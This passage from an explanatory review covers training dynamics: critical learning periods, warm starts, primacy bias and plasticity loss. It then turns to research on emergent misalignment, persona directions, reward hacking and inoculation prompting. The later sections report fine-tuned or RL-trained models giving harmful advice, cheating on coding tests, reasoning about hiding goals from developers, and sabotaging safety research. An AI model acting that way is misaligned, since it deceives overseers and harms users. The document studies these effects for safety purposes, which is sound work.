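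Noise did less harm than blur because it contains nothing to learn, whereas a network trained on blurred photographs learns that fine detail does not exist. That is arguably a wrong rule too, but it concerns which features are worth developing and does not lead to a particular wrong answer.

Early blur harmed deeper networks more. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) found the effect in networks that only multiply and add, so it does not depend on hidden units with thresholds. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) describes a network with two input pathways that carried equally useful information. After early blur in one pathway, the network never learned to combine the two properly, even with plenty of later training on sharp pairs.

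### Restarting the learning rate

Achille and colleagues concluded that no amount of further training could undo the harm. Their training schedule is a reason to doubt this. The learning rate fell by 3% every epoch, so after 140 epochs it was only 1.4% of its starting value. A network that first saw sharp photographs at that point could learn from them only in tiny steps. The researchers also found a critical period when they repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate, but that rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting rate in the main experiment.

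Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the harm in another standard image network and then returned the learning rate to its starting value when the blur ended. This closed nearly all of the gap, and higher restart values worked better than lower ones. The result comes from one author's preprint on one network design and one set of photographs, but it suggests that much of the apparently permanent damage occurred because the training steps were too small to move the network out of its early solution. The drawback of large steps is that they change the whole network, including parts that were working well.

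The harm also depended on the type of fault. At a moderate setting, changes in brightness did not measurably lower accuracy, fog and motion blur lowered it by less than 2 percentage points, and coarse pixels or heavy image compression lowered it more.

Pawlak also degraded the photographs of only some classes. The finished networks confused these classes with others, although their overall accuracy could remain high. When he degraded a single class, the networks often assigned photographs of other things to that class. Only that class had poor pictures during the faulty stage, so the network could have learned "a poor picture means this class". The later confusion might be a remnant of that rule, or the network might never have learned the class well. Giving the finished network poor pictures of the other classes would help to distinguish these explanations.

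### Continuing from an older network

Organisations that receive new data every day would like to continue training yesterday's network (a "warm start") because training a new one takes longer. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) tested whether a warm start affects accuracy. They trained networks on a random half of a set of photographs until the networks had learned it, then continued with the full set. For comparison, they trained new networks on the full set from the start.

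The two kinds of network fitted the training photographs equally well, but the warm-started ones did worse on held-out photographs. With one common training method, they scored 74.4% on the ten-class task, against 78.0% for fresh networks. On a task with 100 classes, the scores were 35.0% and 41.4%. The two kinds did almost equally well on house numbers, an easier task. In some tests, a few epochs on the first half were enough to cause harm.

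The first half of the data came from the same source as the second half and had correct labels, so the later examples had no earlier labelling errors to correct. Ash and Adams suggest that the first round of training may prevent the network from finding the simplest explanation of the full data, so that it fits the new examples by extending a solution that suited only the old ones.

Higher learning rates could also close this gap, but those runs took about as long as training from scratch. Their final weights had little in common with their starting weights, so the networks had apparently lost what they learned in the first round. Pawlak closed the gap completely by restarting the learning rate, but he also trained for 160 epochs on the full data. Neither method saved time, which is the main advantage of a warm start.

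Ash and Adams found a cheaper remedy, which they call "shrink and perturb". Before each new round of training, they changed every weight as follows:

new weight = λ × old weight + a little random noise

Here λ is between 0 and 1. In a simple network with three layers of weights, setting λ to 0.6 multiplies the output scores by 0.6³, or 0.216. Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one leads by 5 points, which gives it a probability of 99.3%. After the scores shrink, it leads by 1.08 points and its probability is 74.6%. The network still gives the same answer, but the slope of the loss with respect to that lead is about 38 times as large.

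A warm-started network is already confident about its old examples, so those examples produce very small gradients and the new ones dominate the training. Shrinking rebalances the gradients from old and new examples. When the researchers added photographs 1,000 at a time, networks with λ = 0.6 matched the accuracy of fresh ones and trained much faster. Stronger shrinking usually improved accuracy further but lengthened training, so an engineer has to choose how much of the saved time to give up for accuracy.

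Shrinking mostly preserves a network's answers, so it would also preserve a wrong rule the network had already learned. Shrinking may make that rule easier to correct, but correcting it still requires examples that contradict it.

### Agents that overtrain on their first experiences

A reinforcement learning agent partly determines its own training data. If it learns badly from its first attempts, its later attempts are also poor and give it less to learn from. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "primacy bias" for an agent's tendency to overfit its early experience in a way that damages the rest of its learning.

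In their most extreme test, they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. After it collected 100 data points, they updated its network 100,000 times on those alone, then returned to normal training. The robot had still not recovered after almost a million new data points.

In a second experiment, the researchers took an agent that was failing because it updated its network nine times for every step it took. They gave its stored experience to a new network of the same design, which quickly learned to run well. The data had been good enough, but the old network could no longer learn from it.

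The remedy was to reset part of the network to random weights at regular intervals while keeping the stored experience (the replay buffer). On a group of simulated robot tasks, resets raised the typical score from 501 to 656. In some tasks the agent did not have this problem, and resets brought no major benefit.

Each reset causes a sudden drop in performance, which could matter if the agent is already in use. Recovery may take only a few thousand steps, but it depends on the replay buffer. Nikishin and colleagues found that regularly emptying the buffer did serious harm. Someone also has to choose how many layers to reset and how often. A drawback of replay is that the agent trains most often on its earliest experiences, because they stay in the buffer longest. Agents that made more updates per step needed the resets more.

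A reset erases a wrong rule along with everything else in the affected layers, but training on the buffer may produce the same rule again. In CoinRun, for example, the old network's stored levels would have given a new network no more evidence that the goal was the coin rather than the end of the level.

The ability to learn can also decline gradually, without a bad start. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) trained networks on long sequences of tasks made from handwritten digits and photographs. Many kinds of network became worse at learning new tasks, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Penalising large weights reduced the problem, especially when combined with small random changes to the weights. The team also developed continual backpropagation, which resets a small fraction of little-used hidden units after each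 example instead of discarding whole layers. This method appeared to preserve the ability to learn indefinitely.

### Early batches and pretraining order in language models

In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar overtraining test on a Llama language model with 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on pairs of better and worse answers to mathematics problems. One copy trained normally, and the other first trained 200 times on a single small batch. The second copy had still not recovered in mathematics when the data ran out. The test was extreme and stopped at that point, so it shows that the effect can last through a whole fine-tuning run but not that it is permanent.

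Resetting a language model to random weights would throw away its pretraining. Liu and colleagues therefore moved some of the weights part of the way back to their values before fine-tuning:

new weights = α × current weights + (1 − α) × weights before fine-tuning

With α at 0.5, the model solved 43.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 41.7% without the reset. Moving the weights all the way back each time reduced the score to 38.3%, close to the 37.7% from before any fine-tuning. Applying the halfway reset to all the weights in each layer, instead of to one component, was just as harmful. The method also needs more computation, because it trains on each batch several times and generates new answers each time. It can undo only what fine-tuning has added, so if the error came from pretraining, the reset moves the model back towards it.

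In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) first used small image networks to test whether early pretraining data can have a similar effect. They trained some networks for 30,000 updates on pictures with random labels, and others on the same kind of pictures with correct labels. They then trained all the networks for another 120,000 updates, three-quarters of them with correct labels and the rest with new random ones. Among the smaller networks, those that had started with random labels ended up much less accurate, but this difference almost disappeared among the largest.

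By the end, the networks had largely stopped giving the random answers they had learned at the start, but the small ones still learned the right answers less well. The small networks also used more of the same hidden units for both tasks than the large ones did. Harwani and Zheng suggest that large networks can learn new material with units that the early data did not shape, although the overlap alone does not prove this.

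Their language-model experiment is harder to interpret. They trained models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. For the first half of training, a model saw either English or one of four other kinds of text: code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, three-quarters of the updates used English and the rest used the other kind. At all three sizes, the models that started with the other kind ended with a higher loss on English.

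But English made up only 37.5% of these models' updates, compared with 87.5% for the models that began with it, so the gap may be due to the amount of English as well as the order. Harwani and Zheng say that each half of training was largely long enough for the loss to settle, which would weaken this objection. Still, even the largest model processed only about 1.4 billion bytes of text, far less than the Apertus models trained on. The amount of data also grew with the size of the model, so the experiment can't show whether a larger model would suffer less on the same data. The evidence on that question comes mainly from the small image networks.

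The proposed remedy is to introduce some of the later data early. Harwani and Zheng replaced 30% of all updates with examples from a fixed tenth of the English text. This lowered the loss on English and the average loss over both kinds of text. But it also raised the English share of updates from 37.5% to about 56%, so some of the benefit may come from a more even mixture and not from the timing. Developers would also need the later data at the start and would have to give up some training on the early data.

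### Reinforcement learning close to the pretrained model

Pretraining may also limit what a language model learns from reinforcement learning. If training changes the weights only a little, a linear approximation predicts the new output well:

f(x) ≈ f0(x) + gradient × change in weights

Here f0(x) is the output before the further training. The gradient measures how much the output changes when each weight changes, and the approximation keeps the gradient fixed at its starting value.

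The two-weight example from the linear networks shows why this makes some corrections difficult. The strength of a feature is p × q, and the approximation predicts that it will change by

q × change in p + p × change in q

| | Feature in use (p = q = 1) | Neglected feature (p = q = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted change when both weights rise by 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Actual change | 0.21 | 0.012 |

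The approximation is nearly exact for the feature in use, but it misses most of the change in the neglected one, because in the real network each weight's effect grows as the other weight grows. Bringing the neglected feature to a strength of 1 takes an increase of 0.99 in each weight, but would take an increase of about 50 if the gradient stayed fixed. A model that stays within the linear range is therefore in the lazy training regime that Kumar and colleagues used to explain the delay in grokking. If correcting a wrong rule requires a neglected feature, training has to take the model outside that range.

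Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tested how well the approximation describes published language models. They measured the difference between each model's probabilities and those of its approximation, with zero meaning the two were identical. The difference was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checks on the answers. For two models fine-tuned on prepared answers, it was 12.7 and 17.9. The internal features had also shifted much less in the models trained by reinforcement learning. The models also differed in their data and starting points, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

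The researchers then trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems grouped by difficulty. It improved mainly on problems it could already solve fairly often. Training on only the hardest groups produced little improvement, even on those problems. Primacy bias is one explanation, but a model that rarely solves a problem also rarely receives a reward for it, so a model without harmful early training would have the same difficulty.

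They also measured the percentage of test problems that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts. Rare successes count heavily in this measure, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it at least once.

| Problems used in training | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
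| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |

Training on easy problems narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Training on hard ones roughly preserved it, and the gains over the starting model are too small to mean much by themselves. Better evidence comes from the problems the starting model had never solved. The model solved more and more of these as training on hard problems continued, but a model trained on the full set did not.

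This progress came with new mistakes on easier problems, which appeared when Nguyen and colleagues extended the training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps. The linear approximation also began to fail during the longer training, a sign that the model was moving beyond its pretrained features. The researchers saw the same trade-off in a small image network that they had pretrained mostly on a few common digits. Reinforcement learning on rare digits helped at first but then made the network forget the common ones.

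Because reinforcement learning leaves the pretrained features largely in place, much of what a model learned in pretraining probably survives it, including mistakes. But a model can use the same features to give different answers, so its rule can change even if its features don't. Early material can also fade when later training leaves it out entirely. In further runs with 100-million-parameter models, Harwani and Zheng trained first on English and then only on another kind of text, and found that the models could forget much of their English. Replaying some of the old text would protect what the models learned from it, but would leave fewer updates for the new text and preserve any errors in the old.

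## Fine-tuning on insecure code, and how far it can be undone

Fine-tuning a language model on a few thousand examples from one subject can change its answers on other subjects. In *Emergent misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. Each answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this broad change emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what a system's developers intended.

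The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the researchers picked the eight because they produced interesting behaviour. The 6% figure is therefore a better guide to how the model usually behaved, though most of its answers were normal on both sets.

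### The same code with a different request

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on the insecure code with a different request in front of it.

| User's request | Answer in the training example | Harmful answers on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Help with code | Secure code | No |
| Help with code | Insecure code, no warning | Yes |
| Insecure code for a security course | Insecure code | Largely absent |

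The second and third rows have nearly identical answers, but different rules fit them. In the teaching examples the user asked for the flaws, so the answers fit the rule "Do what the user asks". In the other examples the user neither asked for the flaws nor was told about them, so the answers fit "Harm the user without telling them" instead. What a model learns from an answer therefore depends on what else in the example could explain that answer.

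*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes one account of this, in which bad answers are evidence about the kind of author who wrote them. Suppose a well-meaning assistant would leave an undisclosed flaw in 1% of its answers and a malicious assistant would leave one in 50%. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds that the author is malicious by 50. If the user asked for flawed code, both would supply it, so the odds stay the same. A language model need not do this calculation, but training on the flawed answers strengthens whatever in the model makes such answers likely.

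In later experiments, models trained on the teaching examples, which had served as the control, also gave misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on these examples. It gave misaligned answers at a significant rate when the test prompts contained cues from that training, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and found that the teaching request did not reduce misalignment. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the undisclosed flaws, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version.

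Nadaf did find a small difference at the first training step. He calculated how much that step would raise the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones on unrelated questions. The version with undisclosed flaws raised it more than the teaching version for 69% of the questions, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two versions shared. Harmless chat also raised it, slightly more than insecure code did, so the measure can detect the effect of the request only when the code is the same.

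### Why a bad character may be easier to learn

The insecure examples fit at least two rules: "put flaws in code but otherwise behave normally" and "act like a malicious character". *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model learns many personas, or characters with consistent habits of speech and behaviour, from the many kinds of speaker in its pretraining text. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the personas that would give such answers, since this lowers the loss. Strengthening a persona also strengthens its other behaviour, so the model changes on tasks outside the fine-tuning data.

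Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that the general rule is easier to learn than the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's group based this on measures of efficiency and stability. If large models behave like the two-weight linear networks, training can strengthen an existing persona quickly, while a new feature for giving bad answers only about code has to grow from almost nothing.

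Loss of safety training cannot fully explain why fine-tuning makes models misaligned. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests and trained it on wrong advice. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did after the same training. They also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers. Although a score contains far less information than a written answer, the model became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". This supports the idea that training was drawing on a character the model already had.

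### Adding and removing a direction

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of change in those numbers. Researchers can add a direction to the activations or remove it while the model runs. If h is the list of activations and d is a direction of length 1, then

adding: new h = h + c × d

removing: new h = h − (h · d) × d

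The strength is c, and h · d measures how much of the direction is present. With h = (2, 3) and d = (0.6, 0.8), h · d is 3.6. Removing the direction leaves (−0.16, 0.12), which contains none of it. Adding the direction with c = 5 gives (5, 7).

Wang and colleagues found their directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers, and tested each by adding its direction to the original GPT-4o. They kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. In ordinary text, the top one was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature.

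OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that adding this direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and that subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. Subtracting it removed almost all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but less from one trained on bad legal advice. Adding a direction too strongly makes a model incoherent, so the researchers limited the strength to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%.

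OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examines the features whose activity fell most after fine-tuning. The largest fall was in a feature tied to the model's usual assistant manner. Restoring that feature's activity brought misalignment below 1% in every fine-tuned model tested. Fine-tuning had apparently weakened the model's usual character as well as strengthening a bad one.

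These tests show that the directions can control a model's behaviour, but not that misalignment can't form without them. Nadaf came closer to testing this. Before any fine-tuning, he had Qwen2.5-14B process the same answers twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and extracted the directions in which the activations differed. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the extracted directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

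But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training examples, so the experiment does not show that a developer could block the broad change and keep the narrow one. Also, only one author ran the experiment, on one model.

### Whether all bad training data uses the same direction

Turner and colleagues (2025) made emergent misalignment easier to study by fine-tuning models on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports instead of insecure code. Wang and colleagues report that one of these models, with 14 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time. Soligo and colleagues (2025) then subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones to find a direction in its activations that represents misalignment. Models trained on different datasets had very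 similar directions, and removing one model's direction from other models' activations made them more aligned.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that this does not extend from advice to code. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In Olmo, a 32-billion-parameter open model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised it to 15.28%.

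This is good evidence against a single direction that works for every model and dataset. It conflicts less with OpenAI's results than it seems to, because OpenAI studied GPT-4o and used a different method to find its directions. Wang and colleagues also found that the insecure-code model had the most distinctive mixture of active features.

Li and colleagues offer another way to predict the damage. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts nearer the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm over 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure comes from averaging over groups of up to 20 prompts and using the layer that gave the best result, so it overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. In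 the advice datasets, nearer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which may explain part of the pattern.

Telling a model to act evil did not produce this pattern consistently. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. Their result rules out a switch that affects every prompt equally, but a model might still adopt a bad persona mainly when a prompt resembles its training data.

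### Narrow data with nothing harmful in it

Training on harmless answers can also change a model broadly. Woodruff reported in *Aesthetic preferences can cause emergent misalignment* (2025) that training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, could have this effect. When Li and colleagues trained a Qwen model on the same dataset, the resulting direction had a similarity of 0.80 to the one from bad medical advice. A taste for bad music doesn't seem to be evidence of malice, so "bad character" may be too specific a name for what such models learn.

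Later in 2025, Betley and colleagues used the term "weird generalization" for the wider class of cases where a narrow habit in the training data changes behaviour more broadly. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Training on the lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment. Training on the highest-rated answers to the same questions also caused it, though to a lesser degree.

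Results like this need careful interpretation because almost any fine-tuning can disrupt a model slightly. Wang and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on ordinary human writing sometimes made it both incoherent and misaligned. When they excluded versions that were too incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset of human writing. Comparing against harmless data on the same subject, like the secure-code control, helps separate the effect of the content from that of fine-tuning itself.

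### Correction with about 120 examples

To test how easily a model recovers, Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. According to OpenAI's summary, the model gave no misaligned answers on the main test after 30 steps of four examples, or 120 examples in total. A table in the paper lists 200 examples instead, which is still only about 3% of the number of insecure examples.

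Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after 35 steps. But the model corrected with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

This looks like very weak entrenchment, but the result depends on the test questions. Dubiński and colleagues also took models trained on insecure code and then trained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The models could pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled a coding task.

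The table shows measurements of the same effect in models trained on a mix of insecure code and harmless chat. It gives the share of misaligned answers to the same questions, with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

| Test and training mixture | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard questions, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| Python format, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
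| Python format, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The rule "misbehave when the prompt looks like code" fits both halves of such a mixture. A model that learns this rule in place of "misbehave everywhere" gives acceptable answers to the standard questions, so they cannot detect it. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern without code when they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Cues from training also brought back misalignment after inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompts so that they allow or request the bad behaviour.

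Secure code may be a better correction than chat, because it contradicts the conditional rule on the requests that trigger it. Wang and colleagues' main test cannot show whether this is true, because it used general questions without a coding format.

### Two of twelve open models

In May 2026, Schreiber and Goldstein questioned how common the effect was. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and trained a second copy of each on secure code. The models completed 240 sentences, including one about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. One model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while its copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

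Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as affected if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure one. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o. Among the open models, it appeared with both random seeds only in DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which have 671 billion and 235 billion parameters. Three others showed it with only one seed.

The secure-code comparison strengthens this design because it subtracts the damage that any fine-tuning might do. But two seeds are too few to estimate how often a model would be affected, and a non-significant result does not prove that there is no effect. The choice of data also mattered. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models tested became misaligned on the same sentences, although many of those sentences concern safety and harm, which the medical examples had directly taught the models to get wrong. The result of two out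 of 12 therefore applies to insecure code on this test and is not a general rate for emergent misalignment.

The researchers also saved copies of each model during training, which lasted about 40 steps. For each affected run, they found the last copy that was not significantly worse than its secure counterpart. On average, these copies had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task. Stopping there would have kept at least 90% of the task in five of the seven affected runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two.

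OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not give access to intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead lowered the learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Neither approach is a general solution. When models were trained on medical advice, misalignment appeared after they had learned only about 39% of the task on average, and no run could keep 90% of the task performance without misalignment.

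Early stopping may also leave misalignment that ordinary prompts do not reveal. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped DeepSeek model behaved about as well as its secure-code counterpart, but the early-stopped Qwen model behaved like the fully trained one.

### Falling loss and rising misalignment

In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that misalignment usually rose as the training loss fell. They then looked for a way to train a model equally well on the narrow data with less broad misalignment. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. None gave clearly better alignment at the same or lower training loss, but the experiment does not rule out that another method would.

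This result seems to weaken the case for early stopping, but the two studies measured different things and used different training data. As in modular addition, the loss can keep falling after a model gives the trained answers nearly every time. Stopping early gives up that last reduction in loss, but this may barely reduce task performance. Financial advice is also closer than code to test questions about making quick money, so it may behave more like the medical advice, where early stopping failed.

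### Training back and forth

In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues tested whether a model's history of misalignment and correction affects how it responds to more training. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They also ran the opposite order.

At first, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the risky advice could misalign the corrected model again, and they report that much of the apparent speed of correction disappeared.

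The equal-length runs show that a correction does not necessarily protect a model against the same bad data later. The researchers judged behaviour mainly with eight questions, so traces of the earlier training could have gone undetected. They also trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged, which may make reversal easier than it would be after training the whole model. Rao and colleagues saw similar trends with medical advice, but their main results come from one model and financial data. Those results do not directly test OpenAI's correction with secure code, but they are a reason to match answer lengths when repeating that experiment.

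## Coding models that learned to cheat during training

Reinforcement learning can produce bad examples by itself, whereas in the insecure-code experiments they were in the training data from the start. If the automatic checks on a coding task have a weakness, an attempt that exploits it earns the same reward as a real solution. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that even a very small share of cheating examples in earlier fine-tuning led to reward hacking in models that otherwise resisted it.

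In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which tested whether this kind of cheating affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents that described them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were open to cheating, and the model learned to cheat.

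The model also misbehaved in situations unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its answers included reasoning about hiding harmful goals from its developers. When they gave it work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It also cooperated with malicious actors. The researchers had told the model how to cheat and picked tasks where cheating worked, so these rates do not estimate how often ordinary training leads to sabotage.

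In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) argue that cheating spreads to broader misalignment because the model already associates the two. This explanation resembles the persona account of emergent misalignment.

### Safety training that covered only chats

MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried to correct the model with standard safety training, which uses chat-like prompts and rewards answers people prefer. Afterwards the model behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks, where a model uses tools and works through many steps.

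The examples used in safety training fit at least two rules, "behave well" and "behave well in chats". Both rules lead to the same behaviour in every chat. Agent tasks would have distinguished them, but the safety training included none. Once the model behaved well in chats, the training had little left to correct. More varied safety training worked better, as we would expect if this explanation is right. The misbehaviour may also have been stronger on agent tasks from the start, because they were closer to the coding tasks on which the model had learned to cheat.

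Hubinger and colleagues had already reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that behaviour they deliberately planted behind a trigger could survive safety training.

How much misalignment remains after a partial correction can vary widely. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of harmless chat. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers to only 0.41% of code-like prompts, though that was about ten times its rate on ordinary prompts, and it had given none before the training on insecure code. The rate was far higher when the researchers mixed the chats in with the insecure code, so chat examples seem to correct much more when they come last.

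Good behaviour can also fail to carry over from one situation to another. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to follow a short list of rules, including never to game an evaluation. They then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. They measured cheating with coding problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. A copy without the rules training went from cheating on 3% of one set of these problems to 38%. The copies with that training also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following the rules did not reduce the cheating. They still cheated less than the other copy on short writing tasks unlike the coding ones, so the early training lasted mainly where the later training did not contradict it.

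### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent the spread during training. The developer adds an instruction requesting or permitting the bad behaviour to the training prompts, and trains the model on the same answers. As with the insecure code requested for a security course, the bad answers then fit both the rule "do what the prompt asks" and a general rule of behaving badly. When people use the finished model, the instruction is absent.

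*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with two harmless habits. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained this way normally picks up both habits. When each training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals.

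Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.1% without the instruction and 95% with it. The instruction then lowers the loss from 6.9 to 0.05. The slope of the loss with respect to the answer's score is 1 minus the probability in size, so the push towards Spanish drops from 0.999 to 0.05, making it about 20 times weaker. The instruction doesn't cover capitals, so the model still learns those from training.

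A follow-up experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this. They first taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then kept the model from learning Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

The same method, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including ones of insecure code and reward hacking. The models still learned the narrow habits in the data, such as writing insecure code, which the instruction did not mention. An instruction that resembled an effective one but left out the bad behaviour did not help.

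In a second paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four settings. In one, they trained a Llama model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using examples in which every review that mentioned the ambiance scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 2 or less. These examples fit both the intended rule, "judge the reviewer's opinion", and a rival rule, "give a high score if the review mentions ambiance". The test reviews reversed the pattern, so relying on ambiance lowered accuracy. With the best wording, telling the model during training to score ambiance reviews higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading examples. Instructions about an unrelated concept did much worse.

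In the coding setting, every training answer was a cheat that worked only on the test shown in the prompt. Two of the four inoculation prompts still produced a model that did better than before training, probably because it also learned from those answers to follow instructions and write valid code. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, later ran a version of this test on a larger Qwen model. The model cheated on 96.3% of held-out problems without inoculation, and on 4.9% with an English inoculation prompt and some correct examples added. The correct examples probably account for part of that drop.

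Choosing the wording is difficult. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually worked better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where they could measure this. But in a test of flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if ..." made the prompt much less effective. According to Anthropic's account of the work, repeating the training data more times also sometimes weakened the protection.

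Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, reran seven setups from the two papers to check a simpler explanation, that a model might link whatever it learns to any fixed prompt and show less of it when that prompt is absent. According to Africa and Holmes, Riché and Warncke attribute part of the benefit to this effect. The effect cannot easily explain the whole benefit, since unrelated prompts did much worse in both original papers.

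### Cheating without the wider misbehaviour

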